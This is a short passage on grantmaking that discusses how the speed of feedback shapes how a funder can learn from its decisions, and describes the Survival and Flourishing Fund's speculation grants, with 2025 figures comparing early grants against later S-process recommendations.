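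The quality of feedback affects how much the funder should try to learn from its choices. If a technical project produces results in weeks, the funder may do best to fund a small first stage and compare the results with the forecast. If the funder will never get feedback, as with a project's effect on catastrophic risk, it can't use a detailed scoring record to learn which reviewers were right. It gains more from asking several people separately and looking for specific reasons why the project might fail.

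Some projects can't wait for a full review. For these, the Survival and Flourishing Fund has "speculation grants", which it can pay before a round has finished. In 2025, organisations that the S-process later recommended had already received about $6.7 million in speculation grants. Only $0.59 million of that exceeded the amounts the recommenders eventually chose. The fund can therefore compare its quick decisions with slower ones, although the comparison isn't an independent test because the earlier grants may have influenced the recommenders.
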